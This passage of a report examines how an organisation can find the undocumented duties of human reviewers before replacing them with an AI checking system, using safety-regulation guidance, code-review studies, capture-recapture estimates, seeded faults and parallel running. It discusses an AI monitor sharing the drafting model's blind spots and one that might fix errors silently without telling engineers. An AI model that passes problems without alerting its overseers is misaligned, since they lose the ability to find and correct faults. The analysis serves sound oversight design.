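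The insurer could run scenarios of its own. A storm might triple the number of claims in a week, or an update might make the drafting system refuse valid claims for water damage. For each scenario, the managers should ask who would notice, who would find the cause, and who would fix the problem before it harmed customers. At present, an auditor who reads several odd refusals in a morning can walk over to the engineers. Without the auditors, the first sign of the faulty update might be a rise in complaints weeks later.

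### Unrecorded knowledge and the Hickson & Welch fire

HSE also warns that most sites have important knowledge, skills, relationships and activities that nobody has recorded, and that a company can lose these unless it makes a specific effort to capture them by talking to the people involved.

Undocumented duties can be lost when the people who do them are moved, even if those people keep their jobs. Esso had moved senior technical staff from its gas plant at Longford, Australia, to offices in Melbourne before an explosion at the plant killed two workers in 1998. Braben and Morris note that the move limited how closely anyone watched the plant. The engineers still worked for Esso, so a map of formal tasks might have shown no gap.

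HSE's own example, described in its report *The fire at Hickson & Welch Ltd* (1994), is a fire on 21 September 1992 at a chemical company in Castleford, Yorkshire. The company distilled a by-product of its main process in a large tank that nobody had opened for cleaning since its installation in 1961. By 1992 the tank contained about 34 centimetres of sludge, rich in compounds that become unstable when hot. The area manager decided to have workers rake it out, and ordered steam heating to soften it first. The advice was to stay below 90°C, but the thermometer was above the sludge and measured the air temperature. The laboratory tested samples before every ordinary distillation, but the manager mistook the sludge for a stable tar and did not have it analysed.

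The heated sludge began a runaway reaction, and a jet of flame shot out of the tank's opening. It cut through a nearby control building, killing two people at once and fatally burning two more. It also set fire to rooms in an office block, where smoke overcame a fifth person, who died two days later. A court later fined the company £250,000.

The year before, Hickson & Welch had removed plant managers and shift supervisors from its management structure. HSE says this left inexperienced team leaders to organise the cleaning and report to an overworked area manager. Its 1994 report advised companies to assess the workload and other effects of restructuring their management and supervision.

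The reorganisation was only one cause. The tank had gone uncleaned for three decades under the old structure, and a more experienced team might also have misjudged the sludge. But the case shows why HSE asks for more than a list of daily tasks. Nobody's routine included cleaning this tank, so a record of a supervisor's ordinary week would not have shown who could recognise the danger.

### Licence condition 36

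HSE's sheet is guidance, and companies may use other methods. Tait and Whitehead point out in *Organisational Change Management* (2017) that in Britain only the nuclear industry has a strict legal framework for managing organisational change. They suggest that other hazardous industries could adopt the nuclear approach voluntarily.

Standard condition 36 of nuclear site licences requires the operator to control any change to its organisational structure or resources that may affect safety. The operator must classify changes by their safety significance and document why each one is safe. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) can order the operator to halt a change, and the operator may not then resume it without ONR's consent. ONR's guide for inspectors, *LC 36* (2026), gives the condition's full wording.

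The operator grades a change by the harm it could do if somebody planned it or carried it out badly, before allowing for any safeguards, so a manager cannot lower the grade by promising good training. The Safety Directors Forum's *Nuclear Baseline and the Management of Organisational Change* (2025), a nuclear industry guide, gives an example scale. A large cut to a function that matters for nuclear safety is at the top and needs an independent assessment, a committee's endorsement, the regulator's agreement and approval by a director or the board. Towards the bottom, a line manager can approve a change to a single post that has little or no effect on safety, though somebody independent still reviews the grade. Managers should assume that any organisational change could affect nuclear safety unless they can justify the opposite.

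Both guides warn against "salami slicing", splitting a large change into small ones that each receive a low grade. If the insurer let one auditor go every two months, none of the six departures would look important enough for the board, and the board would never discuss the end of human review. Making a large change in phases is acceptable if a single proposal covers all the phases and their combined effect.

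The written case compares the organisation before and after the change, and gives the reasons for it, the alternatives, the posts affected, the risks and the plan for managing them. It starts from the nuclear baseline, the operator's record of the posts, staff numbers and skills it needs for safety. ONR expects the operator to justify the organisation's size and structure in this record, not assume that the existing ones are right. A duty list for reviewers should follow the same principle. An entry shows that someone performs a duty, but managers still have to decide whether anyone needs it.

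The nuclear guide normally exempts cases where one person replaces another in the same post, so it could fail to cover informal duties. Braben and Morris distinguish the responsibilities of a role from those of an individual, who may have taken on work that few colleagues know about. The Safety Directors Forum partly covers this elsewhere by recommending a search for "singletons", people who alone hold some technical capability, and it mentions operators who record interviews with long-serving staff before they leave.

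Even in the nuclear industry, managers write many of these cases after making the change, which the forum attributes to senior managers not understanding the process. Cristal had similar trouble with its first system, which it introduced in 2007 and based on HSE's sheet. Few managers adopted it, and documents went missing. In 2015 the company replaced the checklist with a short form that relied on the manager's experience, but the form soon turned out to miss key issues. Cristal's 2017 system begins with 12 yes-or-no questions, including whether the change affects any unique or specialist knowledge. Any "yes" leads to a full risk assessment; otherwise, the manager can submit the change for approval straight away.

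### Drawing the barriers

A bow-tie diagram starts from the accident instead of the job description. The knot in the middle is the event the organisation wants to avoid. Possible causes are on the left and possible consequences are on the right, each joined to the knot by a line. Barriers across the lines on the left prevent the event, and those on the right limit the damage. The analyst writes the name of a responsible person beside each barrier, then crosses out everyone who is due to leave to see which barriers would have no one responsible for them.

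*Key safety roles in organizational changes* (Davidson and Mooney, 2010) describes using the method at a hazardous site that was cutting its staff by 15%. The site drew diagrams of its major accident scenarios and assigned a person to each barrier. It then summarized the results by role to show what would happen if a role disappeared. The site kept the key roles, reassigned the remaining duties of the abolished roles, and planned to write these duties into the final role descriptions. Davidson and Mooney report that the method was easy to follow and exposed gaps, but their report covers one site and doesn't compare the method with others.

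For the insurer, the knot might be a letter that refuses a valid claim. One cause is a missing document, and the barrier is an auditor who calls the customer to ask for it. A second cause is a vaguely worded policy, and the barrier is an auditor who remembers how the insurer settled the point last time. A third is a fault in the drafting system, which an auditor may notice while reading. On the right, the complaints team can reopen the claim if the customer objects, and an auditor can search for other customers with the same problem. Once the managers cross out the auditors, the barriers on the left have nobody to carry them out, and the only remaining barrier on the right depends on the customer complaining.

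The names can also show that barriers are less independent than they look. Suppose that three checks on the same line each miss one error in ten. If they fail independently, one error in a thousand gets past all three:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

If the same auditor performs two of the three checks, removing that person leaves only one check, and the calculated failure rate rises from one in a thousand to one in ten. The true rate is probably higher than one in a thousand even before the auditor leaves, because someone who misunderstands a claim at the first check may well misunderstand it at the second.

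A bow-tie diagram covers only the accidents that someone thought to include. It would probably miss the auditors' role in training new claims handlers, because losing that role might not contribute to a wrong letter for years.

### A checklist of informal duties

People asked to list their tasks tend to start with the formal ones. More specific questions can help them remember the rest. The checklist below has a question for each of eleven duties reviewers may perform, and lists the people most likely to know the answer.

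| Duty | Question that exposes it | Whom to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Deterring careless work | What would you do differently if you knew that nobody would check this? | People whose work the reviewers check |
| Repairing poor inputs | What do you have to fix, find or ask for before you can start? | Reviewers |
| Interpreting vague rules | Which rule did you last have to explain, and did anyone write the answer down? | Reviewers and the people who consult them |
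| Noticing patterns across cases | When did you last report a problem that no single case would have revealed? | Reviewers |
| Passing on knowledge | Who contacts you about things that are not in your queue? | Reviewers and neighbouring teams |
| Training juniors | Where did the people who handle the hardest cases learn to do it? | Senior staff |
| Stopping or escalating | What have you held back in the past year, and whom did you tell? | Reviewers and their managers |
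| Carrying responsibility | When a decision turns out to be wrong, who has to explain it? | Managers and the complaints team |
| Meeting a legal requirement | Which law, licence or contract calls for a second person or a human decision? | Lawyers |
| Reassuring outsiders | Whom have we told that a person checks this? | Sales staff, the press office and whoever deals with regulators |
| Supplying labelled examples | Which automated systems learn from the reviewers' corrections, or use them as a test? | Engineers and data analysts |

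Meeting a legal requirement is strictly a formal duty, since a law or contract records it. It still belongs on the checklist because the reviewers' own procedures may not mention it, and a manager who reads only those procedures could remove a check that the organisation has promised somebody in a contract.

Other staff sometimes know more about the reviewers' duties than the reviewers do. An auditor cannot observe how carefully a claims handler would work without auditors. The handler can give a better answer, but may not be honest with the boss. Sales staff may also have told large customers that a person reads every decision, and never mentioned this to the audit team.

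Engineers use labelled examples, which are cases with the right answer attached, to train an automated system or measure how often it is wrong. A reviewer who corrects a draft produces one as a side effect, since the draft is the case and the correction is the answer. When the reviewers leave, the organisation stops getting these examples. If it also counts errors by counting corrections, its recorded error rate will fall to zero at the same time, making the change look like a success.

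### The duty register

The answers go into a duty register, a table that lists each duty, who performs it, who depends on it and who will own it after the change. HSE advises large organisations to maintain a register of individuals and their safety-related tasks, so that they don't have to start from scratch with every reorganisation. A duty register adds the dependants and the future owner. Three rows from the insurer's might look like this:

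| Duty | Who performs it | Who depends on it | Owner after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read each drafted decision and correct it before the letter goes out (formal) | All six auditors | Customers; the head of claims | The second AI system, under the head of claims |
| Ring customers who forgot to send a repair estimate, so that the drafting system does not refuse their claims (informal) | Two auditors, who make about 50 calls a week | Customers; the complaints team | Nobody yet |
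| Keep a spreadsheet of wrong drafts, with the right decision and the reason (informal) | One auditor | The engineers, who test every new version of the drafting system on it | Nobody yet |

If the auditors left now, no one would be responsible for the second and third duties. The complaints team is in the second row because it would hear from customers whose claims the system had refused for lack of an estimate. The team may not know that two auditors are keeping its workload down.

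The third row affects the replacement. The engineers would probably want to use the spreadsheet to test whether the second AI system can catch the drafting system's mistakes. Once the second system is in use, they would need new examples to check that it still can, because claims and policies change. The managers' plan would therefore remove one of the main ways of telling whether the plan was working.

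It helps to record the purpose of a duty as well as the activity. If the second row said only "ring customers", the managers might look for someone else to make 50 calls a week. Because the row gives the reason, they can also consider a claim form that customers cannot submit without an estimate. They may decide to drop a duty altogether, which Braben and Morris also accept, provided that the organisation does so consciously and understands the implications.

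The register should not include everything the reviewers do. The Safety Directors Forum notes that one could argue a nuclear site's canteen supports safety, since it feeds the people who do safety-related work, but that fully scrutinising every such link would divert attention from more important ones. The insurer can grade each duty as a nuclear operator grades changes, by the harm that would follow if the duty lapsed and nobody had prepared for it. A duty whose lapse could leave hundreds of customers without money they are owed deserves a named owner and a scenario, while organising the office birthday cards needs neither.

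### What people do not mention

All these methods record only what people think to mention. Experienced reviewers may leave out things they do without thinking, such as rereading a claim because the amount is oddly round. They may also see no reason to list a favour as a duty, especially if it breaks a rule. An auditor who lets a colleague correct a mistake before it enters the error statistics is unlikely to tell a manager about it. At Cristal, even managers were wary of what they wrote on the 2012 version of the company's form, because it was open to everyone on the site.

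Other reviewers may exaggerate, because someone who expects to lose a job has a reason to describe every habit as essential. Managers can check these claims with the people who depend on the reviewers, but only if they already know who those people are. The complaints team, for example, will know whether the auditors' calls save it work.

The timing of the list also matters. Human Factors 101's *Organisational change* includes lower morale and fewer "citizenship behaviours", helpful things staff do without being told to, among the possible effects of a reorganisation. If the insurer announces the end of the audit team and compiles the list a month later, the auditors may already have stopped doing some of the work the list is meant to record.

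Finally, some duties are side effects that nobody performs on purpose. Suppose the insurer's drafts wait two days in the auditors' queue, and every week about 30 customers send in a forgotten document during that time. The auditors attach it to the claim and change the decision. A faster system would refuse these claims within minutes. An auditor might mention attaching the documents, but is unlikely to mention that the delay helps customers. The insurer could discover this by comparing the dates on the late documents with the dates on the drafts.

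## Finding the duties that nobody has written down

The insurer's auditors will not remember everything for a checklist or a bow-tie diagram, so its managers need other evidence. They can watch the auditors work, take them through past cases, read the records their work leaves in the computer systems, and ask the people who receive their work. A study of programmers at Microsoft combined most of these sources and found that only a small part of what reviewers wrote served the main purpose people gave for code review.

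### Code review at Microsoft

In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) studied why Microsoft's programmers reviewed one another's code changes and what resulted. They drafted their own interview questions using an outside firm's earlier interviews with 23 employees. They watched 17 developers and testers each review a real change, and interviewed them afterwards. To see what reviewers wrote when they weren't being observed, they took 200 random discussions from the company's review tool, CodeFlow, and sorted the 570 comments by subject. Finally, they ran two surveys, which 165 managers and 873 programmers answered.

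Finding defects was the top reason for 44% of the managers and 44% of the programmers. But only 14% of the comments were about defects, making defects the fourth most common of nine categories. Most of these pointed out small logic errors, such as an overlooked special case, and five concerned security. The largest category, at 29%, was code improvement, which means making a program tidier or easier to read without correcting an error. Questions and answers about what a change was for were the second largest category.

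The gap doesn't measure the value of review. One comment that closes a security hole may be worth more than every remark about variable names, and good code gives reviewers few defects to comment on. Bacchelli and Bird considered whether good code explained the gap, but thought the interviews suggested a different cause. Reviewers complained that colleagues looked for easy errors, and said that the hardest part of reviewing was understanding the change.

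All but one of the interviewees also gave passing on knowledge as a reason for review, although the researchers' guide had no question about it. Only 12 of the 570 comments were specifically about it. Someone who had read the comments alone would have put teaching at about 2% of the activity and might well have left it out of the plan for a replacement. People told Bacchelli and Bird that review spreads knowledge, but the researchers had no "hard evidence" of how often it does, so their study is more useful for finding duties than for measuring them.

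### Watching reviewers work

Bacchelli and Bird asked their volunteers to get in touch when the next review task arrived, so that the observer would see real work and not a demonstration. One observer attended each session and asked to be treated as a newcomer to the team. Most reviewers then explained what they were doing as they went along, without prompting. The observers had worked in software themselves, which helped them follow what they saw.

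A developer preparing a change for review named two colleagues as reviewers and added a mailing list as an optional third. When the observer asked why, he said he wanted everybody on the team to know about the change before he made it. In CodeFlow's records, the list would probably have looked like a reviewer who never replied. The same habit came up frequently in later interviews, so by asking about one small action, the researchers had learned that programmers used review to tell their team about changes.

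An observer at the insurer might see an auditor stop at a claim, open a file from two years ago and ring a garage. The observer will want to know what made her stop, but it is usually better to note the time and ask at the end of the hour, because constant questions change the pace of the work.

People tend to follow the rules when they know someone is watching. An auditor who normally skims simple claims may read every line while she is being observed, and she is unlikely to do a colleague a favour that breaks procedure.

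Observation can also miss rare duties. If a duty comes up on one working day in twenty, a two-day visit has only a one-in-ten chance of including it. Bacchelli and Bird shortened their observations after the first five or six because each new one resembled those before it. That is a sensible reason to stop watching ordinary work, but unusual duties could still come up in other weeks.

### Interviews about particular cases

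For the unusual weeks, an interviewer can use the critical decision method. The psychologist Gary Klein and two colleagues developed it in the 1980s in a project with fire commanders for the US Army Research Institute. Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, explain why ordinary questions work badly with these commanders. An experienced commander recognises a fire as a familiar kind and thinks of the usual response. He uses it unless he can see that it won't work, and seldom compares it with other options. Somebody who decides this way may find it hard to give reasons, but can usually describe a particular fire.

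The interview has four stages:

1. The expert chooses an incident, preferably from the past three months, in which experience made a difference or something went wrong.
2. The expert tells the whole story with as few interruptions as possible. Klein and MacGregor found that people cooperated better with a listener than with an interrogator.
3. The two of them put the events on a timeline, with what the expert could see and knew at each moment.
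4. The interviewer goes back to the points where the expert's view of the situation changed or a different action was possible. What did you notice? What might someone with less experience have done? What would have happened if you had done nothing?

One commander ordered a crowd to move back because he remembered an earlier fire in which a billboard fell into the street after its supports burned away. He probably would not have mentioned billboards if asked to list his duties.

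Suppose an auditor at the insurer chooses a morning in March when she held back 40 refusals. The timeline shows that she had read three letters citing the same exclusion for storm damage, thought this odd, and walked over to an engineer. She then searched for customers who had already received the same letter. Asked what a new auditor would have done, she says he would have corrected the three letters and carried on. The story reveals three informal duties (noticing the pattern, warning the engineers, and finding the customers already affected) and some of the people who depend on them.

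Because the method looks for incidents that tested someone's experience, it tends to miss dull work, such as a morning spent ringing customers for repair estimates. Klein and MacGregor found that people remembered critical incidents well even after a year or more, partly because they had thought about and discussed them since. But a story told many times may have become neater than the event. The analyst also has to infer much of how the expert made each decision.

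The choice of whom to interview also matters. Klein and MacGregor warn that the best experts may be too busy to take part, that less talkative ones may not want to, and that rank and years of service are imperfect guides to skill. Experts may also avoid contradicting one another in public. The insurer should therefore interview its auditors one at a time, include the quiet ones, and, if two were present for the same case, ask both about it.

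### Messages, edits and escalations

Most reviewers work on computers that keep some record of what they do. At the insurer, an analyst could compare drafts with the letters that went out and sort the differences by reason. They could also look at overrides, where an auditor reversed the system's decision, and escalations, where an auditor passed a claim to somebody senior. Messages from people whose claims are not in the auditors' queue are especially useful, because these people are writing for reasons that no procedure covers.

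Bacchelli and Bird's analysis of the comments is a good model. They took a random sample, which prevents an analyst from picking the memorable examples. They put each comment on a card and grouped the cards until themes appeared, with no categories set in advance, and more than one person took part in the sorting. An analyst who started with the auditors' job description would probably sort everything under the duties already in it.

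Records can cover a whole year, including the storm in March, and the auditors did not know that anyone would study them. But the records leave out conversation. Microsoft's reviewers told Bacchelli and Bird that they went to talk to the author in person about a change between 20% and 40% of the time. They did this mostly to understand the change, so an analyst with only the written comments would have missed many of the explanations. Records also seldom include the reason for an edit, and they cannot show the mistakes that review deterred.

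Reading people's messages can damage the search as well as their privacy. If the auditors hear that managers are reading their messages, they will use the telephone instead. The insurer should tell the auditors what it will read and why, and read only messages about claims.

### The people who receive the output

An analyst can also trace where the reviewers' output goes. The analyst takes the last ten things the complaints team received from the auditors and asks what the team did with each one and what would have happened without it. Asking about real examples gets better answers than asking whether the auditors are useful in general.

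How a question is asked can change the answers considerably. In the Microsoft surveys, 17% of programmers gave finding a better solution as their main reason for review, while only four of the 165 managers mentioned it. The programmers chose from a list that included better solutions, and the managers answered an open question. Part of the gap may therefore come from the list reminding programmers of that reason, rather than from managers not knowing what their staff get from review. An interviewer can ask the open question first and then show the list.

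Recipients may not know whom they depend on, as was the case with the newspaper's lawyer. They also have little reason to call a service unimportant when someone else does the work. If the complaints team describes the auditors' 50 weekly calls as essential, the managers could ask whether the team would take over the calls, which would need five hours a week at six minutes each. The team's willingness to spend that time will be better evidence of the calls' value than its description of them.

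### What a work-to-rule reveals

A recent dispute in Ireland shows how far a work-to-rule, in which staff do only what is written, can help to find informal duties. The Irish Times' *More than 100,000 public sector workers to begin industrial action on Wednesday* (2026) reported that unions told their members not to do overtime, attend training or cover for absent colleagues at short notice. Nurses and midwives would skip most meetings that did not concern patients, and would stop cooperating with audits and information requests not directly related to immediate care. Special needs assistants in schools could withdraw from breakfast clubs that they helped to run voluntarily.

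Each instruction points to someone who had been relying on the work, such as the parents who used the breakfast club or the office that compiled the audit. The Irish Times expected the public to notice little at first, except in workplaces that were already short-staffed and depended on people covering for one another. The same duty may therefore matter much more in one office than in another.

However, a union chooses which duties to withdraw to put pressure on an employer, so the duties that stop may not match the informal ones. The Journal's *Teachers won't supervise children outside official school hours, INTO says* reports that primary teachers planned to stop supervising pupils before and after the school day. In the schools concerned, this supervision used extra hours from a national pay agreement, so it was at least partly a formal duty. The union left alone the activities that teachers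 took part in voluntarily outside school hours. A list of what stopped would therefore have included the supervision and missed the voluntary work. The nurses' instructions likewise protected safe patient care, where an undocumented duty might matter most.

These reports describe what unions told people to do but don't measure what went wrong as a result. Some jobs also have too few rules for the method to work. *Working to Rule?* (2026), a blog post by telescoper, an academic at Maynooth University, explains that the university teachers' union had not joined the work-to-rule because academic contracts specify very little about hours or duties.

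No manager should provoke a dispute to get this information, but instructions from an old dispute may still be on file. The insurer could also ask each auditor to read the job description and list everything that would stop if they did only what it says. This takes about an hour, but it works only if the auditor is willing to answer honestly.

### When jobs depend on the answers

The programmers Bacchelli and Bird studied had little reason to mislead them, because review was only one part of their work and the study was not about whether to abolish it. The insurer's six auditors know that the managers want to replace them, so they may exaggerate to keep their jobs, or withhold information they think managers will use to build the replacement. One auditor might do both, insisting that the spreadsheet of wrong drafts is indispensable but staying vague about how she decides what goes into it.

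Managers have interests too. Someone who has promised the board a saving of 240 hours a week can easily dismiss a duty as a habit. HSE lists enthusiasm for a plan, pressure from a parent company, tight budgets and stress among the reasons managers struggle to be objective during a reorganisation. It recommends that independent experts, from inside or outside the company, review the plans and assessments. HSE gives no figures for how often staff exaggerate or managers refuse to listen, so an organisation must choose remedies largely by reasoning about its own case.

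The most direct remedy is to settle the auditors' future before the interviews start. The insurer could promise each of them another job or a fixed payment, whatever the search finds. This removes much of their reason to exaggerate or withhold information. But it costs money, and it fails if the auditors don't believe the promise, for instance because the company broke a similar one three years ago. A cheaper step is to talk to former auditors who have retired or moved to other teams. They have less at stake, but they may remember a version of the job that no longer exists.

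Interviewers can also ask for a recent example of each duty and the name of somebody who benefited. If an auditor says that the team makes 150 calls a week and the telephone log shows 50, the duty is real but smaller than claimed. Applying this test strictly would exclude every duty that leaves no trace, such as deterring careless work, so an unconfirmed duty should go into the duty register, marked as unconfirmed. Anonymous surveys, which Bacchelli and Bird used, are little help here because a manager can easily guess which of six auditors wrote an answer.

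Managers can commit in advance to changing the plan if certain findings emerge, and write down what those findings are. For example, they might agree to keep two auditors if more than 100 customers a month would otherwise lose money they are owed. The insurer can also let someone with no stake in the savings add duties to the register over the managers' objections, and require managers to give a written reason whenever they drop a duty. An outsider will know less about insurance claims, and a consultant who hopes for more work may start to favor the conclusions managers want. The written reasons may be poor, but if complaints rise a year later, people can check what the managers knew.

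### Estimating what remains unfound

Even after an honest search, the managers won't know how many duties they have missed. They can estimate the number roughly with capture-recapture, a method biologists use to work out how many animals live in an area. The biologists catch some animals, mark and release them, and later check how many of a second catch are marked. If most are, the first catch must have included most of the population.

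In the insurer's case, the list from interviews has 24 duties and the list from records has 18, with 12 on both. The records therefore contain half of the duties found in interviews. If they also contain half of all duties, the total is twice 18, or 36.

More generally, suppose that there are *N* duties, that interviews find each one with probability *p*, and that records find each one with probability *q*. The interviews should then find *Np* duties and the records *Nq*. If the two searches are independent, *Npq* duties should be on both lists. Multiplying the first two numbers and dividing by the third leaves *N*:

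(*Np* × *Nq*) / *Npq* = *N*

24 × 18 / 12 = 36

The two lists together contain 24 + 18 − 12 = 30 different duties, so about six remain unfound. With such small numbers, some researchers prefer an adjusted formula, which *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* applied to two disease databases. It adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end:

(25 × 19) / 13 − 1 ≈ 35.5

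The difference hardly matters here, because the assumptions are a much larger source of error than the arithmetic.

The most doubtful assumption is that the searches are independent and every duty is equally easy to find. Suppose that there are really 50 duties. Half are conspicuous, and each search finds 80% of them. The other half are obscure, and each search finds only 20%. Interviews and records would then each find 25 duties (20 conspicuous and five obscure), and 17 would be on both lists (16 and one). The formula gives

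25 × 25 / 17 ≈ 37

The managers would have 33 duties on their lists and believe that about four were missing, when 17 were. The overlap is large because both searches found the same conspicuous duties, and in the formula, a large overlap implies that the searches were thorough. If no auditor mentions a duty and no computer records it, it does not affect the estimate.

The estimate can also be too high. If interviews mainly find duties that auditors carry out by talking, and records mainly find those they carry out in writing, few duties will be on both lists. An overlap of six instead of 12 would raise the estimate to 72. *Mapping and population size estimates of people who inject drugs in Afghanistan* used the method on a hidden population, and it describes both kinds of bias and corrects for them by comparing three sources. *Estimating the number of injection drug users in greater Victoria,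 Canada* points out that independence cannot be tested with only two sources.

Software engineers have tested the method on a problem closer to the insurer's. Researchers introduced it to software inspection in 1992 to estimate how many faults a team of inspectors had missed, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Petersson, Thelin and colleagues, 2004). Each inspector's list of faults serves as one catch. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam found in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* that software work does not fully meet the method's assumptions, and that the estimates of remaining faults are too low.

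In *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997) checked the estimates against documents whose faults were already known. NASA professionals had each searched these documents alone. The researchers combined their results into every possible team of different sizes and calculated an estimate for each team. The typical estimate was too low, and no version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. With four or five, the best versions, which allow some faults to be harder to find than others, were typically wrong by 5% to 16%. In *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models and the Detection Profile Method*, Briand, El Emam and Freimut (1998) warned that even a version that is usually accurate can occasionally be very inaccurate.

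The insurer has only two searches, so its estimate of six missing duties is of the least reliable kind. Duties are also harder to count than faults or animals. One analyst may write "explains the storm exclusion" and another "helps handlers with policy wording", and somebody has to decide whether these are the same duty. If the managers overlook two of the 12 matches, the estimated total rises from 36 to about 43. The estimate also does not show how much harm overlooking the missing duties could cause, and one of them might matter more than the 30 already on the lists.

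The managers can improve the estimate by keeping the searches separate at first. Bacchelli and Bird let each stage of their study shape the next, which helps to find more but makes the results overlap. If the insurer's interviewers choose their cases from the escalation log, the interviews and the records will agree for that reason. Two people should therefore make the first two lists independently and share them only after calculating the estimate.

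A third search can then test the estimate. If 30 of 36 duties are known, five in every six that an observer finds should already be on the lists. If someone watches the auditors for two weeks and finds 20 duties, about 17 should be familiar and three new. If eight are new, that is already more than the six that were supposed to be missing, and the managers should keep looking.

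## Testing what happens when the reviewers are absent

The invented insurer's managers now have a list of what their six auditors do, but they don't yet know how well the second AI system would read drafts in the auditors' place, or what else would suffer without them. Four tests can partly answer these questions before anyone leaves. The managers can plant errors and record who catches them, run the second system beside the auditors without acting on its verdicts, let the system and the auditors take turns deciding, and send the auditors away for a few days. Only the last two tests expose customers to the new arrangement's mistakes, so the managers should save those for the end and stop if an earlier test goes badly.

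### Seeded faults

A seeded fault is an error planted on purpose to measure how often a reviewer, human or machine, catches such errors. Over eight weeks, the insurer could plant 400 errors among the 16,000 drafts that the auditors read, and give the second AI system 400 comparable ones. Before any letter is sent, somebody checks it against a list of the planted errors and removes any that got through. Because the managers know how many errors they planted, they can calculate the share that each side missed, which they can't do from a log of corrections. They need both results, because if they tested only the machine and it caught 84%, they would have nothing to compare that with.

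Airport software routinely adds a picture of a gun or a bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, and tells the screener who spots it that the threat was not real. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, many countries require the system, and screeners whose monthly score falls below a set standard must take remedial training.

Planting errors can change the performance being measured. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that people find a target less often when it is rare, for example when it appears in 2% of searches instead of 50%. They also decide more quickly that nothing is there. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* points out that projected threats make targets more frequent and give screeners feedback they would otherwise rarely get. The insurer's auditors might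 therefore catch more errors during the test than in an ordinary month. A system that reads each draft separately would not improve in this way, so the comparison would favour the auditors. If the effect is large, it is also a reason to keep planting errors for as long as people review the drafts.

Planted faults can make machines look like better reviewers than they are for a different reason. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested twelve AI models as reviewers of code that describes computer chips. Each model reviewed two versions of each design, one with a planted bug and one with a real bug that another AI model had introduced while writing the code. The models missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) but only 9 of 504 planted ones (1.8%). This may be because a planted bug changes a single visible symbol, while a real one is in code that a model generated to look right.

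The same models rejected more than a fifth of the correct designs, which a test made up only of faulty ones would not have revealed. If the insurer's second system flagged a fifth of sound drafts, somebody would have to reread about 400 a week, which would take 36 hours at 5.4 minutes each. The answer key needs checking too. Most models missed 30–50% of one group of bugs in *RTLReviewBench*, which looked like a blind spot until the researchers audited the simulations that decided which designs were faulty.

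The alternative to planting errors is to replay old ones. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) collected bugs that people had confirmed and fixed, traced each to the change that introduced it, and gave those changes to AI reviewers, which missed more than 20% of the bugs. That figure is weak evidence of whether people would have done better, because the collection contains only bugs that people eventually found. The insurer's spreadsheet of wrong drafts has the same bias, since it contains only errors that the auditors caught.

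Comparing results on planted and replayed errors can show whether the checking system shares the drafting system's blind spots. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes dividing the checking system's miss rate on the drafting system's own errors by its miss rate on independently planted ones. A ratio of 1 means the two systems fail independently. Suppose the drafting system gets 40 letters a week wrong, and the checking system misses 16% of planted errors but 32% of those in the spreadsheet. The ratio is 2. Managers who relied on the planted errors would expect about six wrong letters a week to get through, when the true number is nearer 13.

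Ghanem hypothesizes that two models with similar training tend to find the same mistakes plausible. A high ratio could also mean that the planted errors were too obvious. The insurer can check this by giving both sets to claims handlers who have not seen them before. If the handlers also find the planted errors much easier to spot, those errors were probably too obvious.

Seeding can also test some informal duties. The managers could submit an invented claim without a repair estimate and see whether anyone rings the customer. They could put the same wrong storm exclusion into three drafts on one morning and see whether anyone tells the engineers. The second system may correct all three letters without alerting anyone, because nobody has asked it to.

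### Parallel running

In parallel running, the old reviewers and their replacement work on the same or comparable cases, and somebody compares the results. In the safest version, the replacement's verdicts have no effect. The second AI system records what it would have done with each draft, and the auditors' decision goes to the customer. Unlike seeding, parallel running uses errors that really occur.

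The auditors should record their verdict before they can see the machine's. Ghanem cites research in which people relied less on a machine's answer if they had to form a judgement first. An auditor who sees the machine's verdict first may simply agree with it, and the two columns will match for that reason.

Where the columns differ, a third person has to decide which verdict was right, preferably without knowing which one came from the machine. Counting every disagreement as the machine's mistake would assume that the auditors are always right. The third person should also read a sample of the cases where the machine and the auditors agreed, because an error that both missed won't show up as a disagreement.

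The auditors also improve the files. If they have already phoned a customer for a missing estimate, the replacement system gets a complete claim and handles it well, but after they leave it will get the claim without the estimate. The managers should therefore give the system each file as it stood when the draft was finished. During a parallel run, the auditors will still be explaining policy wording to handlers and warning the engineers, so the run can measure how well the replacement reads files but cannot show what happens when the auditors' other work stops.

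### What a clean run proves

Suppose the second system makes 16,000 decisions during an eight-week parallel run without a serious miss, which the managers have defined as wrongly refusing a claim worth more than £10,000. This would not show that serious misses never happen.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, warned surgeons against the same conclusion. Surgeons were reporting series of keyhole operations without a death or even a complication, but a complication that is absent from a series can still occur later. Eypasch and colleagues recommended a simple rule that the statistician Hanley had published in 1983. If an event has not occurred in *n* cases, and *n* is more than 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/*n*.

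The rule follows from asking how high the failure rate *p* could be before a clean run became surprising. If failures are independent, the chance of none in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

The insurer makes 104,000 decisions a year, so its clean run still allows

104,000 × 3 / 16,000 ≈ 20 serious misses a year

The run would have to continue without a failure for 62,400 decisions, or about 31 weeks, to bring the limit down to five a year. The limit is also valid only if somebody would have noticed every failure. If the auditors catch only 85% of serious errors, the current limit rises to about 23 a year.

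Twenty is an upper limit and a poor forecast. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* cautions that using such limits in later predictions or decisions to be conservative can backfire, and recommends using all the available information. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against using the rule to compare two options. If the auditors made 10 serious misses last year, comparing that count with the machine's upper limit of 20 would make the machine look twice as bad, even though it has made none. The clean run doesn't show that the machine is better, either. At the auditors' rate, 16,000 decisions would contain about 1.5 serious misses on average, so a system exactly as good as the auditors would have a clean run about one time in five.

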